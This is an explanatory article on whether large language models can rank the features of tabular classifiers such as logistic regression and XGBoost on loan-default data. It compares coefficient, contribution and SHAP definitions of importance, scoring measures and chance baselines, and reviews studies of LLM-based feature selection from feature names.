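# Can large language models rank a tabular classifier's features without access to its parameters?

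## What is a feature-importance ranking, and what is the language model allowed to see?

A tabular classifier predicts an outcome from one row of a table, whose columns are called features. A lender's table might have one row per loan, with columns for the borrower's income and credit score and the size of the loan, and the classifier turns each row into a probability that the borrower will default. A feature-importance ranking orders the features by how much they affect these predictions. Researchers normally compute the ranking from the classifier itself, either by reading its parameters or by running it many times. Recently, some have instead described the problem to a large language model in a prompt and asked it for the ranking.

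In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, for example, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers to predict loan default, using 39,239 loans made through the US lender LendingClub between 2007 and 2011. Each loan has 24 features and a label, which is 1 if the lender wrote the loan off and 0 if the borrower repaid it. Repaid loans outnumber defaults by about six to one. One borrower rents a home in California, earns $30,000 a year and wants to borrow $2,000 over 36 months for a holiday. This borrower has a FICO score (the standard US credit score) between 680 and 684 and already uses 75.3% of the available revolving credit. A classifier takes this borrower's features and outputs a probability of default. The ranking should show which of the 24 features mattered most to that probability.

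One of the two classifiers is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The other is XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. XGBoost can represent thresholds and interactions (for example, a large loan might matter only when income is low), and it has no single weight per feature.

### Importance for one prediction, and for many

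*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) distinguishes global explanations of a classifier as a whole from local explanations of a single prediction. The two can differ a lot when the classifier behaves differently for different combinations of features.

Global importance can be computed from local importance. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, compute a local value for every feature in every row, then average each feature's absolute values over the rows. With the signs left in, a feature that raises the prediction for half the borrowers and lowers it for the other half would average out to roughly zero.

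The average hides rare but large effects. Suppose a past bankruptcy moves the prediction by 2 units for one borrower in a hundred and by nothing for the rest. Its global importance is 0.02. A feature that moves every prediction by 0.05 ranks above it globally, although the bankruptcy matters forty times as much for the borrowers it affects. Lundberg and colleagues found this pattern in a model of mortality risk fitted to 14,407 people, where some medical measurements with low global importance were extremely important for particular individuals. So a language model could give a sensible global ranking that is still wrong for a particular borrower.

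### Coefficients, contributions and SHAP values

A logistic regression computes the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_M x_M$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability, $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$ for a given borrower, $\beta_j$ is that feature's coefficient, $\beta_0$ is a constant called the intercept, and $M$ is the number of features. The coefficients are the classifier's parameters and stay the same for every borrower, while the feature values change.

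The product $\beta_j x_j$ is the coefficient contribution of feature $j$. A positive product raises the log-odds of default and a negative one lowers it. The products and the intercept add up exactly to the log-odds. A ranking sorts the features by the absolute size of their products. Text columns need one more step, because a regression accepts only numbers. Geng and colleagues split home ownership into four yes-or-no columns (mortgage, own, rent, other), then add the four contributions so that home ownership has a single entry in the ranking.

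XGBoost has no such products, so the usual choice there is SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP as an application of the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payout is the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. In an example from *Shapley Values*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a model predicts a price of 300,000 euros for an apartment when the average prediction is 310,000. The nearby park might contribute +30,000, the floor area +10,000, the second-floor location 0 and a ban on cats −50,000, which add up to the difference of −10,000.

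To find these shares, write $v(S)$ for the prediction one would expect knowing only the values of the features in a set $S$. With no features known, $v$ is the average prediction; with all of them known, it is the actual one. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \,\subseteq\, \text{features other than } j} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the expected prediction from revealing feature $j$ after the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when $j$ comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can come second.

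Averaging over orders is needed because features can interact. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only if two yes-or-no features are both "yes", and each is independently "yes" half the time. The average output is 1/4. For a case where both are "yes", revealing one feature raises the expected output to 1/2, and revealing the other raises it to 1. The feature revealed second therefore gets twice the credit, although the two play identical roles. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 3/8, which add up to the full gap of 3/4 between the average output and the output for this case.

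The Shapley rule is the only one with four properties that Aas and colleagues list. The shares add up to the gap. Features that contribute equally to every set get equal shares. A feature that never changes the prediction gets zero. If a classifier is a sum of smaller ones, as a tree ensemble is, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the smaller classifiers.

For a linear model the formula collapses. Aas and colleagues prove that if the features are statistically independent, then

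$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \mathrm{E}[x_j])$$

where $\mathrm{E}[x_j]$ is the feature's mean. The proof is short. An unknown feature enters $v(S)$ as its coefficient times its mean, and a known one enters as its coefficient times its actual value. Revealing feature $j$ therefore changes the expectation by $\beta_j x_j - \beta_j \mathrm{E}[x_j]$ no matter what else is already known, and averaging a constant returns the constant.

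In a logistic regression, this formula applies to the log-odds, since the probability is a curved function of the sum. Aas and colleagues regard the choice between explaining probabilities and explaining log-odds as a practical one. The formula also assumes that features are independent, which is plainly untrue of loan data. The LendingClub table, for example, has separate columns for the borrower's lowest and highest FICO scores, which are a few points apart. When features are dependent, whether the formula holds depends on how one fills in the unknown values. For a linear model, it still holds if one draws them from the whole table, but generally not if one draws them only from rows that resemble the known values.

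### Three correct rankings of the same three features

For example, a linear model might have three independent features with coefficients (0.8, −0.5, 0.1) and means (0.5, 1, −2). The case to explain has the feature values (1, 3, 4).

| | Coefficient | Value | Mean | Coefficient contribution | SHAP value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 3 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
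| Feature 3 | 0.1 | 4 | −2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Order by absolute size | 1, 2, 3 | | | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1 |

All three orders are correct. The coefficient is the change in the output per unit of the feature, and feature 1 has the largest. The contribution is the amount a feature adds to the sum for this case, and feature 2 has the largest because its value is 3. The SHAP value is how far a feature moves the output for this case from the output for the average case. Feature 3 ranks second by SHAP value, despite its tiny coefficient, because its value of 4 is far from its mean of −2.

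The SHAP values here add up to zero because the model's output for this case equals its average output (both are −0.3, leaving out the intercept). The individual values are still far from zero, because a large negative value for feature 2 cancels two positive values.

How the data is recorded also affects the definitions differently. Switching income from dollars to thousands of dollars multiplies its coefficient by a thousand, which can move it from the bottom of a coefficient ranking to the top, but leaves its contribution and SHAP value unchanged. Moving a scale's zero point changes the contribution but not the coefficient or the SHAP value. For example, FICO scores run from 300 to 850, but a lender could record them as points above 300. On the original scale, a FICO score with any appreciable coefficient makes a large contribution for every borrower, including one whose score is exactly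 average.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to report choices such as the reference point. For a linear model with independent features, contributions and SHAP values differ only in the reference point, which is a row of zeros for contributions and a row of means for SHAP values.

Tests of language models have used all three definitions to determine the correct ranking. In *In-Context Explainers*, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) compare the language model's answers for logistic regressions with the coefficients. Geng and colleagues use coefficient contributions for their logistic regression and SHAP values for XGBoost. But the prompts don't specify a definition. Kroeger and colleagues ask for the most important features "driving the output", and Geng and colleagues ask which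 features "most likely contributed" to the prediction. A language model that used one definition would score lower under another, so some of the measured disagreement could come from the difference in definitions alone.

### Why ask a language model?

One reason is the amount of computation. The exact Shapley formula runs over every subset of the features, and 24 features have about 16.8 million subsets. In practice people use approximations, but these still need many runs of the classifier. Kroeger and colleagues used 500 samples for SHAP and 1,000 for LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs around one case. Their prompts to the language model contained 16 samples.

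This argument about computation is weaker when the parameters are available, so it mostly concerns classifiers that one can run but whose parameters one cannot see. For a logistic regression, computing the contributions takes one multiplication per column. For tree ensembles such as XGBoost, Lundberg and colleagues published TreeExplainer, an algorithm that computes exact SHAP values quickly by working through the trees.

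Lack of access to the classifier's parameters is a separate reason to ask a language model for a ranking. A bank may buy its scoring model from a vendor, or an auditor may have only a file of past decisions. Geng and colleagues mention settings where a computed ranking is hard to obtain, and a language model will produce a ranking from whatever information someone gives it.

The last reason is readability. US lenders have to give applicants reasons for certain credit decisions, and most applicants can't use a table of SHAP values. A language model can turn the table into sentences, but it doesn't need to compute the ranking itself to do that.

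### What the prompt can contain

"Without access to the parameters" covers very different situations, depending on what the prompt contains. The person who wrote the prompt may have had full access to the classifier, even if the language model has none.

| What the prompt contains | What its writer needs from the classifier |
| --- | --- |
| Feature names only | Nothing |
| One case with its prediction | One output |
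| Input-output pairs | Many outputs, usually through query access |
| Other cases with their computed rankings | The parameters, or enough queries to compute rankings |
| The computed ranking itself | The same, for the very case in question |

With **feature names only**, the prompt lists the columns, states the outcome and asks for a ranking. The language model must then rely entirely on its domain prior, which is what it learned from its training text about, for example, income and default. Because the prompt is the same for every borrower and every classifier built on the same table, it can produce a global ranking at best, and that ranking cannot reflect differences between the logistic regression and XGBoost.

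**One case with its prediction.** Geng and colleagues give the language model the role of a credit risk analyst and show it the borrower's 24 named feature values and the predicted probability of default to four decimal places. The model can use the values to tailor its answer to the borrower, since a 75.3% utilisation rate stands out more than the column name alone. The prediction adds very little information about the classifier. For a logistic regression, it gives one equation in which an unknown intercept and 24 or more unknown contributions add up to a known log-odds. Infinitely many sets of coefficients satisfy that equation, including at least one for every possible ranking of the features with nonzero values.

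**Input-output pairs** give the language model evidence of how the classifier behaves. Kroeger and colleagues start from the case to be explained, add small random changes to its values, run the classifier on the altered cases and put 16 of the results in the prompt. They write each result either as the altered values with the resulting label or as the change in each value with the change in the label. They also replace the feature names with letters, so the language model can make little use of its domain prior. In one version of the prompt, they ask the language model to think about the question. In another, they ask it to go through the features one at a time, rate each from 0 to 100 and insert it into a ranking it builds as it goes.

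Input-output pairs can in principle be enough to determine the ranking. If they included exact probabilities, one more pair than there are coefficients would determine a logistic regression completely, provided the inputs varied enough. Kroeger and colleagues show the language model only the predicted class, 0 or 1, so each pair carries much less information.

Some prompts contain **solved examples**, each with a case, the classifier's output and the ranking that a standard method computed for it, followed by a new case with the ranking left blank. Kroeger and colleagues pick the solved cases at random. Geng and colleagues use the two borrowers with the highest and lowest predicted probability of default in the training data. For the logistic regression, the riskiest borrower requested a loan of 25,000 dollars over 60 months at 21.7% interest, and the ranking starts with loan amount, monthly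 payment and loan sub-grade. The safest has a recorded income of 6,000,000 dollars, and the ranking starts with annual income. Such examples reveal something about the reference rankings, including which of the three definitions applies. A language model could also improve its score by repeating features that appear in the example rankings.

Geng and colleagues also run a condition in which the language model sees the computed ranking itself. The prompt lists all 24 features in the right order, with instructions to copy the list without rearranging it based on credit-risk knowledge. This condition measures copying, which is relevant to using language models to word an explanation, but it does not test whether they can find one.

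### Zero-shot, few-shot and in-context learning

The usual names for these prompts come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no solved examples. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. GPT-3's few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit. Geng and colleagues call their prompt with two borrowers as solved examples few-shot, and their prompt with only the borrower's values and the prediction zero-shot.

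In-context learning is the language model's use of such examples. The examples affect the model's output only while they are in the prompt, because its weights do not change. In fine-tuning, by contrast, developers adjust the weights on hundreds or thousands of examples. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the zero-shot case involves no learning in the traditional sense.

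Prompts with input-output pairs are zero-shot with respect to ranking, although Kroeger and colleagues describe them as in-context learning. The 16 examples in the prompt show the classifier's task, which is to turn a row into a label, and none shows a finished ranking. The language model has to infer an order of importance from the classifier's behaviour without an example of how to do it.

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a language model given examples learns a new task on the spot or recognises one it met in training. This difference matters much more here than in most uses, because a language model that recognises "loan default" and lists the usual risk factors may produce the same ranking as one that has inferred something about this classifier.

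## How is a ranking scored, and what would guessing score?

Researchers either compare a language model's ranking with the reference ranking, or alter the language model's top-ranked features and measure how much the classifier's output changes. Either kind of score needs to be compared with the score from guessing, which depends on the measure. With 24 features, a random ranking averages 0.04 on one common measure and 0.83 on another.

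### Comparing two rankings

Suppose a loan classifier has only six features, and these are the two rankings for one borrower:

| Position | Reference | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Income | FICO score |
| 2 | Interest rate | Interest rate |
| 3 | FICO score | Loan amount |
| 4 | Loan amount | Income |
| 5 | Loan term | Loan term |
| 6 | Home ownership | Home ownership |

Overlap@K is the share of the reference's top K features that also appear in the language model's top K:

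$$\text{Overlap@}K = \frac{|T_K \cap \hat{T}_K|}{K}$$

Here $T_K$ is the reference's top K features and $\hat{T}_K$ is the language model's. The two top threes share interest rate and FICO score, so Overlap@3 is 2/3. Order within the top three doesn't affect the score.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, introduced the same measure as feature agreement. They had interviewed 25 data scientists about when two explanations of a prediction disagree. The set of top features was the most critical information for 21 of them, and 18 also paid close attention to the order of those features. Since 24 thought that raw importance values from different methods were not comparable, the paper's measures use only ranks and signs.

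Rank agreement is stricter than Overlap@K because it counts a feature only if it has the same position in both top-K lists. In the example, only interest rate does, so rank agreement at K=3 is 1/3.

Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of features. Six features make 15 pairs. The two rankings order 11 of them the same way and 4 in opposite ways (income against each of the three features the language model ranks above it, and FICO score against interest rate). Tau is the difference between these two counts divided by the number of pairs, (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47. Some papers report the share of pairs in the same order, here 11/15, and call it pairwise rank agreement. If there are no ties, tau is twice that share minus one.

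None of these measures accounts for how much the features differ in importance. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two linear models, one with coefficients 0.99 and 0.01 and the other with 0.99 and 0.98. A given explanation gets the same score on both models. A language model that swaps two nearly equal features is therefore penalized as much as one that swaps a dominant feature with an irrelevant one.

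### Perturbing the features

A neural network has no coefficients to serve as a reference, so for neural networks Kroeger and colleagues used two measures that need no reference ranking. The first is the prediction gap on important features, or PGI. It adds small random noise to the top K features, holds the others fixed, and averages the absolute change in the predicted probability:

$$\text{PGI} = \mathrm{E}\,\bigl[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\bigr]$$

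Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is the case and $x'$ is its noisy copy. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) instead holds the top K features fixed and adds noise to the rest. A good ranking should have a high PGI and a low PGU. Kroeger and colleagues average over 10,000 noisy copies, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both measures can be computed by querying the classifier, without access to its parameters.

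For a linear model, one can work out both by hand. Normal noise with standard deviation σ on one feature moves the output by $|\beta_j|\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$ on average. For the three-feature model in the previous section, with coefficients 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1, noise of 0.1 gives:

| Feature ranked first | PGI at K=1 | PGU at K=1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 | 0.064 | 0.041 |
| Feature 2 | 0.040 | 0.064 |
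| Feature 3 | 0.008 | 0.075 |

The formula does not use the case's own feature values. PGI and PGU therefore favour feature 1, which has the largest coefficient, although feature 2 has the largest contribution and the largest SHAP value for that case. So both measures have a built-in definition of importance, which for linear models is the coefficient.

Rawal and colleagues argue more generally that PGI is close to the quantity LIME optimises and that, as the noise shrinks, it comes to favour the classifier's gradient, the change in output per unit of each feature. They also tested PGI and PGU on ten classifiers whose decisions are based on a protected attribute such as race, but which were rigged so that SHAP or LIME would attribute those decisions to a harmless feature. A sound measure should give a higher score to explanations that identify the protected attribute. PGI failed to do so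 for three classifiers and PGU for seven.

Their alternative, AXE, takes the features an explanation ranks highest and finds the rows of the table most similar to the case being explained on those features alone. It then checks whether the classifier's outputs for these rows predict its output for the case. AXE passed all ten tests and needs only a file of past inputs and outputs. However, a feature the classifier doesn't use can also predict its output if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

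### Chance levels

Suppose a table has M features and someone ranks them at random. Each of the reference's top K features then has a K in M chance of landing in the random top K. On average $K \times K/M$ of them do, and dividing by K gives an expected Overlap@K of K/M. For the 24 features in the LendingClub data, this comes to:

| K | Chance level of Overlap@K | Lowest possible score |
| --- | --- | --- |
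| 4 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.208 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.625 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.833 | 0.8 |

The last column is above zero for large K because two lists of 20 features out of 24 must have at least 16 in common. An Overlap@20 of 0.9 is only 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score, the same as an Overlap@4 of 0.5.

At K=4, a random list misses all four reference features 46% of the time, because 4,845 of the 10,626 ways to choose four features out of 24 include none of them. A random list has exactly one hit 43% of the time, two hits 11% of the time, and three or more less than 1% of the time. So for any one borrower, a single hit is weak evidence that a ranking is better than guessing.

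A random ranking of M features has an average rank agreement of 1/M for any K, because each position is equally likely to hold any feature. With 24 features, that is 0.042. A random ranking's Kendall's tau over all features averages zero. PGI and PGU depend on the classifier, so their chance levels have no such formula, and researchers have to find them by scoring random rankings.

Scores on different data sets are not comparable unless one adjusts for the number of features. Kroeger and colleagues average feature agreement over K = 1, 2 and 3. Their Blood data set, used to predict whether blood donors will donate again, has only four features, so the chance level is 0.50. Their random baseline scored 0.502. Their Adult data set, used to predict whether someone in a census earns more than $50,000, has 13 features, so the chance level is 0.15. A feature agreement of 0.5 is therefore no better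 than chance on Blood but more than three times chance on Adult.

In another of their tables, K runs up to M, the number of features. The scores there appear to be averages over every K, including K = M, where agreement is always perfect. If so, guessing would score (M + 1)/(2M) on average, which is 0.625 for Blood and above one half for any dataset.

### Kendall's tau over the shared features

Geng and colleagues compute Kendall's tau only over features that appear in both top-K lists. In the six-feature example, the two top-three lists share two features, and the language model puts those two in the wrong order. Tau over the shared features is therefore −1, although tau over all six is 0.47.

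With 24 features and K=5, a random top five shares about one feature with the reference on average. Tau needs at least two shared features to form a pair, so it is undefined for the 73% of random lists that share fewer. Another 23% share exactly two, so tau is computed from a single pair and must be 1 or −1. Averaging the defined values over hundreds of borrowers produces a moderate-looking number with a narrow confidence interval, but that average covers only a minority of the borrowers, most of them with a single pair. Counting the undefined cases as zero moves the average towards zero for a reason unrelated to ordering.

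This affects real results. Without solved examples, the language models' top fives for XGBoost shared, on average, only slightly more than one feature with the reference. At K=20 the problem disappears, because the two lists share at least 16 features, which form at least 120 pairs. The simplest fix is to compute tau over all 24 features whenever the language model returns a full ranking.

### The same list for every case

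Random guessing is easy to beat. A constant ranking, which gives every case the same list, is a stronger baseline. For Overlap@K, the best constant list consists of the K features that appear most often in the reference's top K, and its score is the average of their frequencies. If four features each appear in the reference's top four for 70% of borrowers, listing those four every time scores 0.70 without using any information about the individual borrower.

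A constant ranking's score depends on how much the reference varies from case to case. Coefficients are the same for every case, so when they are the reference, the right constant ranking scores a perfect 1. Rawal and colleagues object to judging local explanations against coefficients because repeating one explanation for every case would score well. The logistic regression scores in Kroeger and colleagues' test therefore measure how well a language model recovers one global ranking, although each prompt is about a single case.

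Coefficient contributions and SHAP values vary between cases, but perhaps not by much. In Geng and colleagues' solved examples for the logistic regression, the safest borrower's top four features are annual income, the two FICO scores and loan sub-grade. The riskiest borrower's top four include only loan sub-grade of these. A sample ranking from their copying test, apparently for the same classifier, has all four at the top. A constant list of these four features would score 1, 0.25 and 1 on the three borrowers, averaging 0.75 against a chance level of 0.167. Three borrowers, two of them chosen as extremes, are far too few to estimate the baseline, but they suggest that it could be several times the chance level.

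Kroeger and colleagues report a random baseline, and Geng and colleagues mention the chance level, but neither group reports the score of a constant ranking. Researchers already have the reference rankings, so they could easily add this baseline by choosing the constant ranking on training cases and scoring it on the test cases. A language model that beats chance but not the constant ranking has learned at most which features usually matter.

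The constant ranking also explains how a language model can score below chance. With a new random guess for each of 500 borrowers, the mean Overlap@4 will almost always fall between 0.15 and 0.18. But a language model tends to give similar borrowers similar lists. If neither its list nor the reference's top four changed between borrowers, a list picked at random would score zero on all 500 borrowers 46% of the time. A mean well below the chance score of 0.167 can therefore come from repeating one wrong list, and doesn't necessarily mean that the language model ranked the features backwards.

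### How SHAP scores against coefficients

The choice of reference can make an established method look worse than guessing. Kroeger and colleagues checked how often each method's top feature had the largest coefficient in a logistic regression. Besides Blood and Adult, they used Recidivism (criminal records of defendants) and Credit (credit card customers who may default).

| Data set | Random baseline | SHAP | Gradient × Input | Gradient |
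| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Recidivism | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Credit | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Adult | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

SHAP identified the "correct" feature in 2% of Adult cases and 21% of Recidivism cases. It measures something different from coefficient size, since even the feature with the largest coefficient has a small SHAP value for anyone close to the average on that feature. This could be true of capital gains in Adult for most people, since few have any.

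The gradient's perfect scores are equally uninformative, because the gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so for a logistic regression it gives the same ranking as the coefficient contributions that Geng and colleagues use as their reference. The ranking that counts as fully correct in their test would therefore get the top feature right 2% of the time under the other test's standard.

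Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) had found the same pattern in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark of attribution methods, with 1,000 test cases per data set. For a logistic regression on applications for home-equity credit, SHAP's feature agreement with the coefficients was 0.195, against 0.149 for random rankings and 0.910 for LIME. SHAP was also only slightly above random on PGI, scoring 0.045 against 0.039, while the gradient scored 0.076. One would expect this if PGI also favours large coefficients.

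Beating SHAP at finding the largest coefficient is therefore little evidence that a language model is a better explainer. On Adult, a random ranking also beats SHAP at this.

### Disagreement among attribution methods

Attribution methods also disagree with each other when none of them is treated as the standard. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on two tabular data sets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, which has seven features describing criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some cases, meaning that one method's ranking partly reversed the other's. Disagreement was generally stronger on the second, a credit-risk data set with 20 features.

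Much of the disagreement was between methods that estimate coefficients and methods that estimate contributions. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case. Gradient × Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference point to the case. Agreement between the two groups was poor. Integrated Gradients can belong to either group, depending on whether one multiplies the averaged gradient by the feature values. Kroeger and colleagues left out that multiplication, and in their test the method matched the coefficients perfectly.

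Random sampling explains little of the disagreement. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues ran SHAP over all 128 subsets of the features, so its values had no sampling error. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran SHAP and LIME repeatedly on the same 120 Adult cases, using a random forest classifier. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and the top three features typically did not change. Even replacing each person's exact age with one of three age bands left SHAP's median rank correlation at 0.979 or higher. A SHAP ranking is therefore a stable target once the method and its settings are fixed.

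Some disagreement is unavoidable. Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements all at once. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem: Explanation Consensus as a Training Objective* (2023) describes another response, training the classifier so that different methods agree about it, but this doesn't help with a classifier that already exists.

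People often choose an explanation method by habit or by what looks right. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Intuition is a poor basis for choosing a standard to test language models against, because a language model's domain prior may well match the same intuition.

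SHAP is still a reasonable standard for XGBoost, since its definition is explicit and TreeExplainer computes it exactly. But a score against it measures only agreement with SHAP values. Such scores would be easier to interpret if the prompt stated which definition of importance to use, and if the results included the score of another established method, such as LIME, against the same reference. If LIME and SHAP share only two of their top four features, a language model that also matches two of SHAP's has done no worse than LIME. And if a language model scored near chance against coefficients, contributions and SHAP values alike, differences in definition would be unlikely to explain the low scores.

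## How much can be predicted from feature names alone?

Given only the names of the features and the outcome, GPT-4 can choose features that predict the outcome nearly as well as those that standard statistical methods choose from the data. Researchers have mostly tested this as a way to choose features for a new model rather than to explain an existing classifier. A ranking based on names can match a classifier's own ranking only to the extent that the classifier relies on the features one would expect.

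### Yes-or-no answers

Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, used GPT-3 to decide which columns to keep when training a model. Their prompt described the prediction task, gave a few worked examples with explanations, and ended with the name and description of a new feature. GPT-3 had to continue with "Y" if the feature was important for the task and "N" if it was not. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), Choi and colleagues could compute a graded score:

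$$\text{score} = \log p(\text{Y}) - \log p(\text{N})$$

Choi and colleagues kept the features that GPT-3 scored above a threshold. To test the method, they mixed the columns of two unrelated data sets. The scores completely separated house-price features from wine-quality features. When they mixed breast-cancer measurements with census columns, the method also kept a few census columns, such as age and gender, which are plausible risk factors. Adding the census columns had lowered a classifier's accuracy from 89.4% to 85.1%, and training on the selected features brought it back to 89.4%.

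Selecting features from 2018 California census records to predict whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes is a harder test than telling wine acidity from house prices. GPT-3 kept 59 of 281 features. A random forest trained on these had an accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.74 with all the features and 0.63 with 59 random ones. Logistic regression improved only slightly, from 0.94 with all the features to 0.95 with GPT-3's selection. The LASSO, a regression that penalises large coefficients and so sets many of them to zero, also reached 0.95 with the features it selected from the data.

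### Three ways to ask

Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024), in *LLM-Select*, used the text of the answer instead of token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their best models. They compared three procedures:

- **LLM-Score** asks for a number between 0 and 1 for one feature at a time. The language model never sees the other features.
- **LLM-Rank** lists all the features and asks for them in order of importance.
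- **LLM-Seq** asks for the next feature to add to a selection. After each choice, the researchers train a model on the features chosen so far and add its cross-validation score to the next prompt.

LLM-Seq therefore gives the language model some information from the data, and only LLM-Score and LLM-Rank are pure tests of names.

Jeong and colleagues ran all three with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). They used 14 small data sets with 7 to 27 named features each, on subjects such as credit risk, reoffending, diabetes and house prices. For each ranking, they trained a logistic or linear regression on the top 10% of features, then the top 20%, and so on up to all of them. They summarised performance by the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average across these selections.

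The performance measure for the seven classification data sets was AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Data set | Random selection | LASSO | GPT-4, LLM-Score | GPT-4, LLM-Rank | Llama-2 7B, LLM-Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German credit risk | 0.697 | 0.730 | 0.756 | 0.757 | 0.733 |
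| Bank marketing | 0.741 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.703 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.704 | 0.778 | 0.750 | 0.772 | 0.736 |
| COMPAS | 0.769 | 0.807 | 0.819 | 0.813 | 0.792 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.727 | 0.783 | 0.781 | 0.782 | 0.713 |
| Australian car prices | 0.786 | 0.914 | 0.887 | 0.900 | 0.853 |
| YouTube channels | 0.695 | 0.826 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.811 |
| Average | 0.731 | 0.817 | 0.816 | 0.821 | 0.763 |

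On average, GPT-4 matched the LASSO without seeing any rows of data. It did less well on the other seven data sets, where the outcome is a number. The LASSO had a lower error than both LLM-Score and LLM-Rank on all seven, and GPT-4's scores closed 62% to 91% of the gap between random selection and the LASSO. The comparison somewhat favours the LASSO, because it selects features for a linear model and the researchers trained linear models on the selected features.

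The smaller language models were unreliable. Selecting features by Llama-2 7B's scores worked less well than selecting them at random on the bank marketing and diabetes data. Adding a description of the data set, example scores or example reasoning to the prompt did not consistently help any model, although GPT-4 benefited slightly.

Jeong and colleagues also tested GPT-4's scores on seven much larger data sets, each with about 3,000 features after categories were split into yes-or-no columns. When only the top 30% of features were kept, GPT-4's selections did best overall on the four census data sets. On the three hospital data sets, they matched those of HSIC-Lasso, a method that can also detect nonlinear relationships.

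Token probabilities added little. Jeong and colleagues ran LMPriors, which uses them, on the three Llama-2 models and compared it with the average of their own procedures. Their procedures did better in 22 of the 42 comparisons, and LMPriors did better in the other 20.

### Descriptions compared with sample values

Li, Tan and Liu (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection*, tested whether language models score features better from a few rows of data or from a description in words. They used ten data sets with GPT-4, ChatGPT and two Llama-2 models. One prompt described the data set and a feature. The other listed the feature's values next to the outcome's values for 16, 32, 64 or 128 rows. With both prompts, the language model scored one feature at a time, and Li and colleagues trained a regression on the top 30% of features.

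Descriptions gave better selections in every comparison except the one with the smallest Llama-2 model on classification. More rows did not reliably help. When the rows increased from 64 to 128, all four language models chose worse features for classification, which Li and colleagues attribute to difficulty with long inputs. These language models date from 2023 and early 2024, so current ones may not have this problem.

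GPT-4 with descriptions was also competitive with three conventional methods that used the full data. Its average AUROC was 0.783. The best conventional method, which selects features that are informative about the outcome but not redundant with each other, averaged 0.798, and the other two averaged 0.779 and 0.758.

Names are less useful in specialised fields. Li and colleagues found that language models had trouble with gene identifiers in a data set on lung cancer survival, so the researchers retrieved a description of each gene from a public database. Even then, the selected features predicted the order of patients' survival times only slightly better than a random selection (0.657 against 0.652 on a concordance measure).

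Without meaningful names, a language model has no basis for ranking features. When Jeong and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "feature_1", selecting features by GPT-4's scores did worse than selecting them at random on 11 of the 14 small data sets. One would expect results close to random, and it's unclear why they were worse.

### Useful features and used features

All these tests measure whether a feature is useful for predicting the outcome in a dataset, not whether a particular classifier uses it. The two FICO columns in the LendingClub table, for example, are about equally useful, but a logistic regression could put nearly all its weight on one of them. A feature-selection method could pick the other column with no loss, but a feature-importance ranking for that regression would be wrong if it put that column first. A classifier can also use a useless feature because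 it happened to correlate with the outcome in a small training set.

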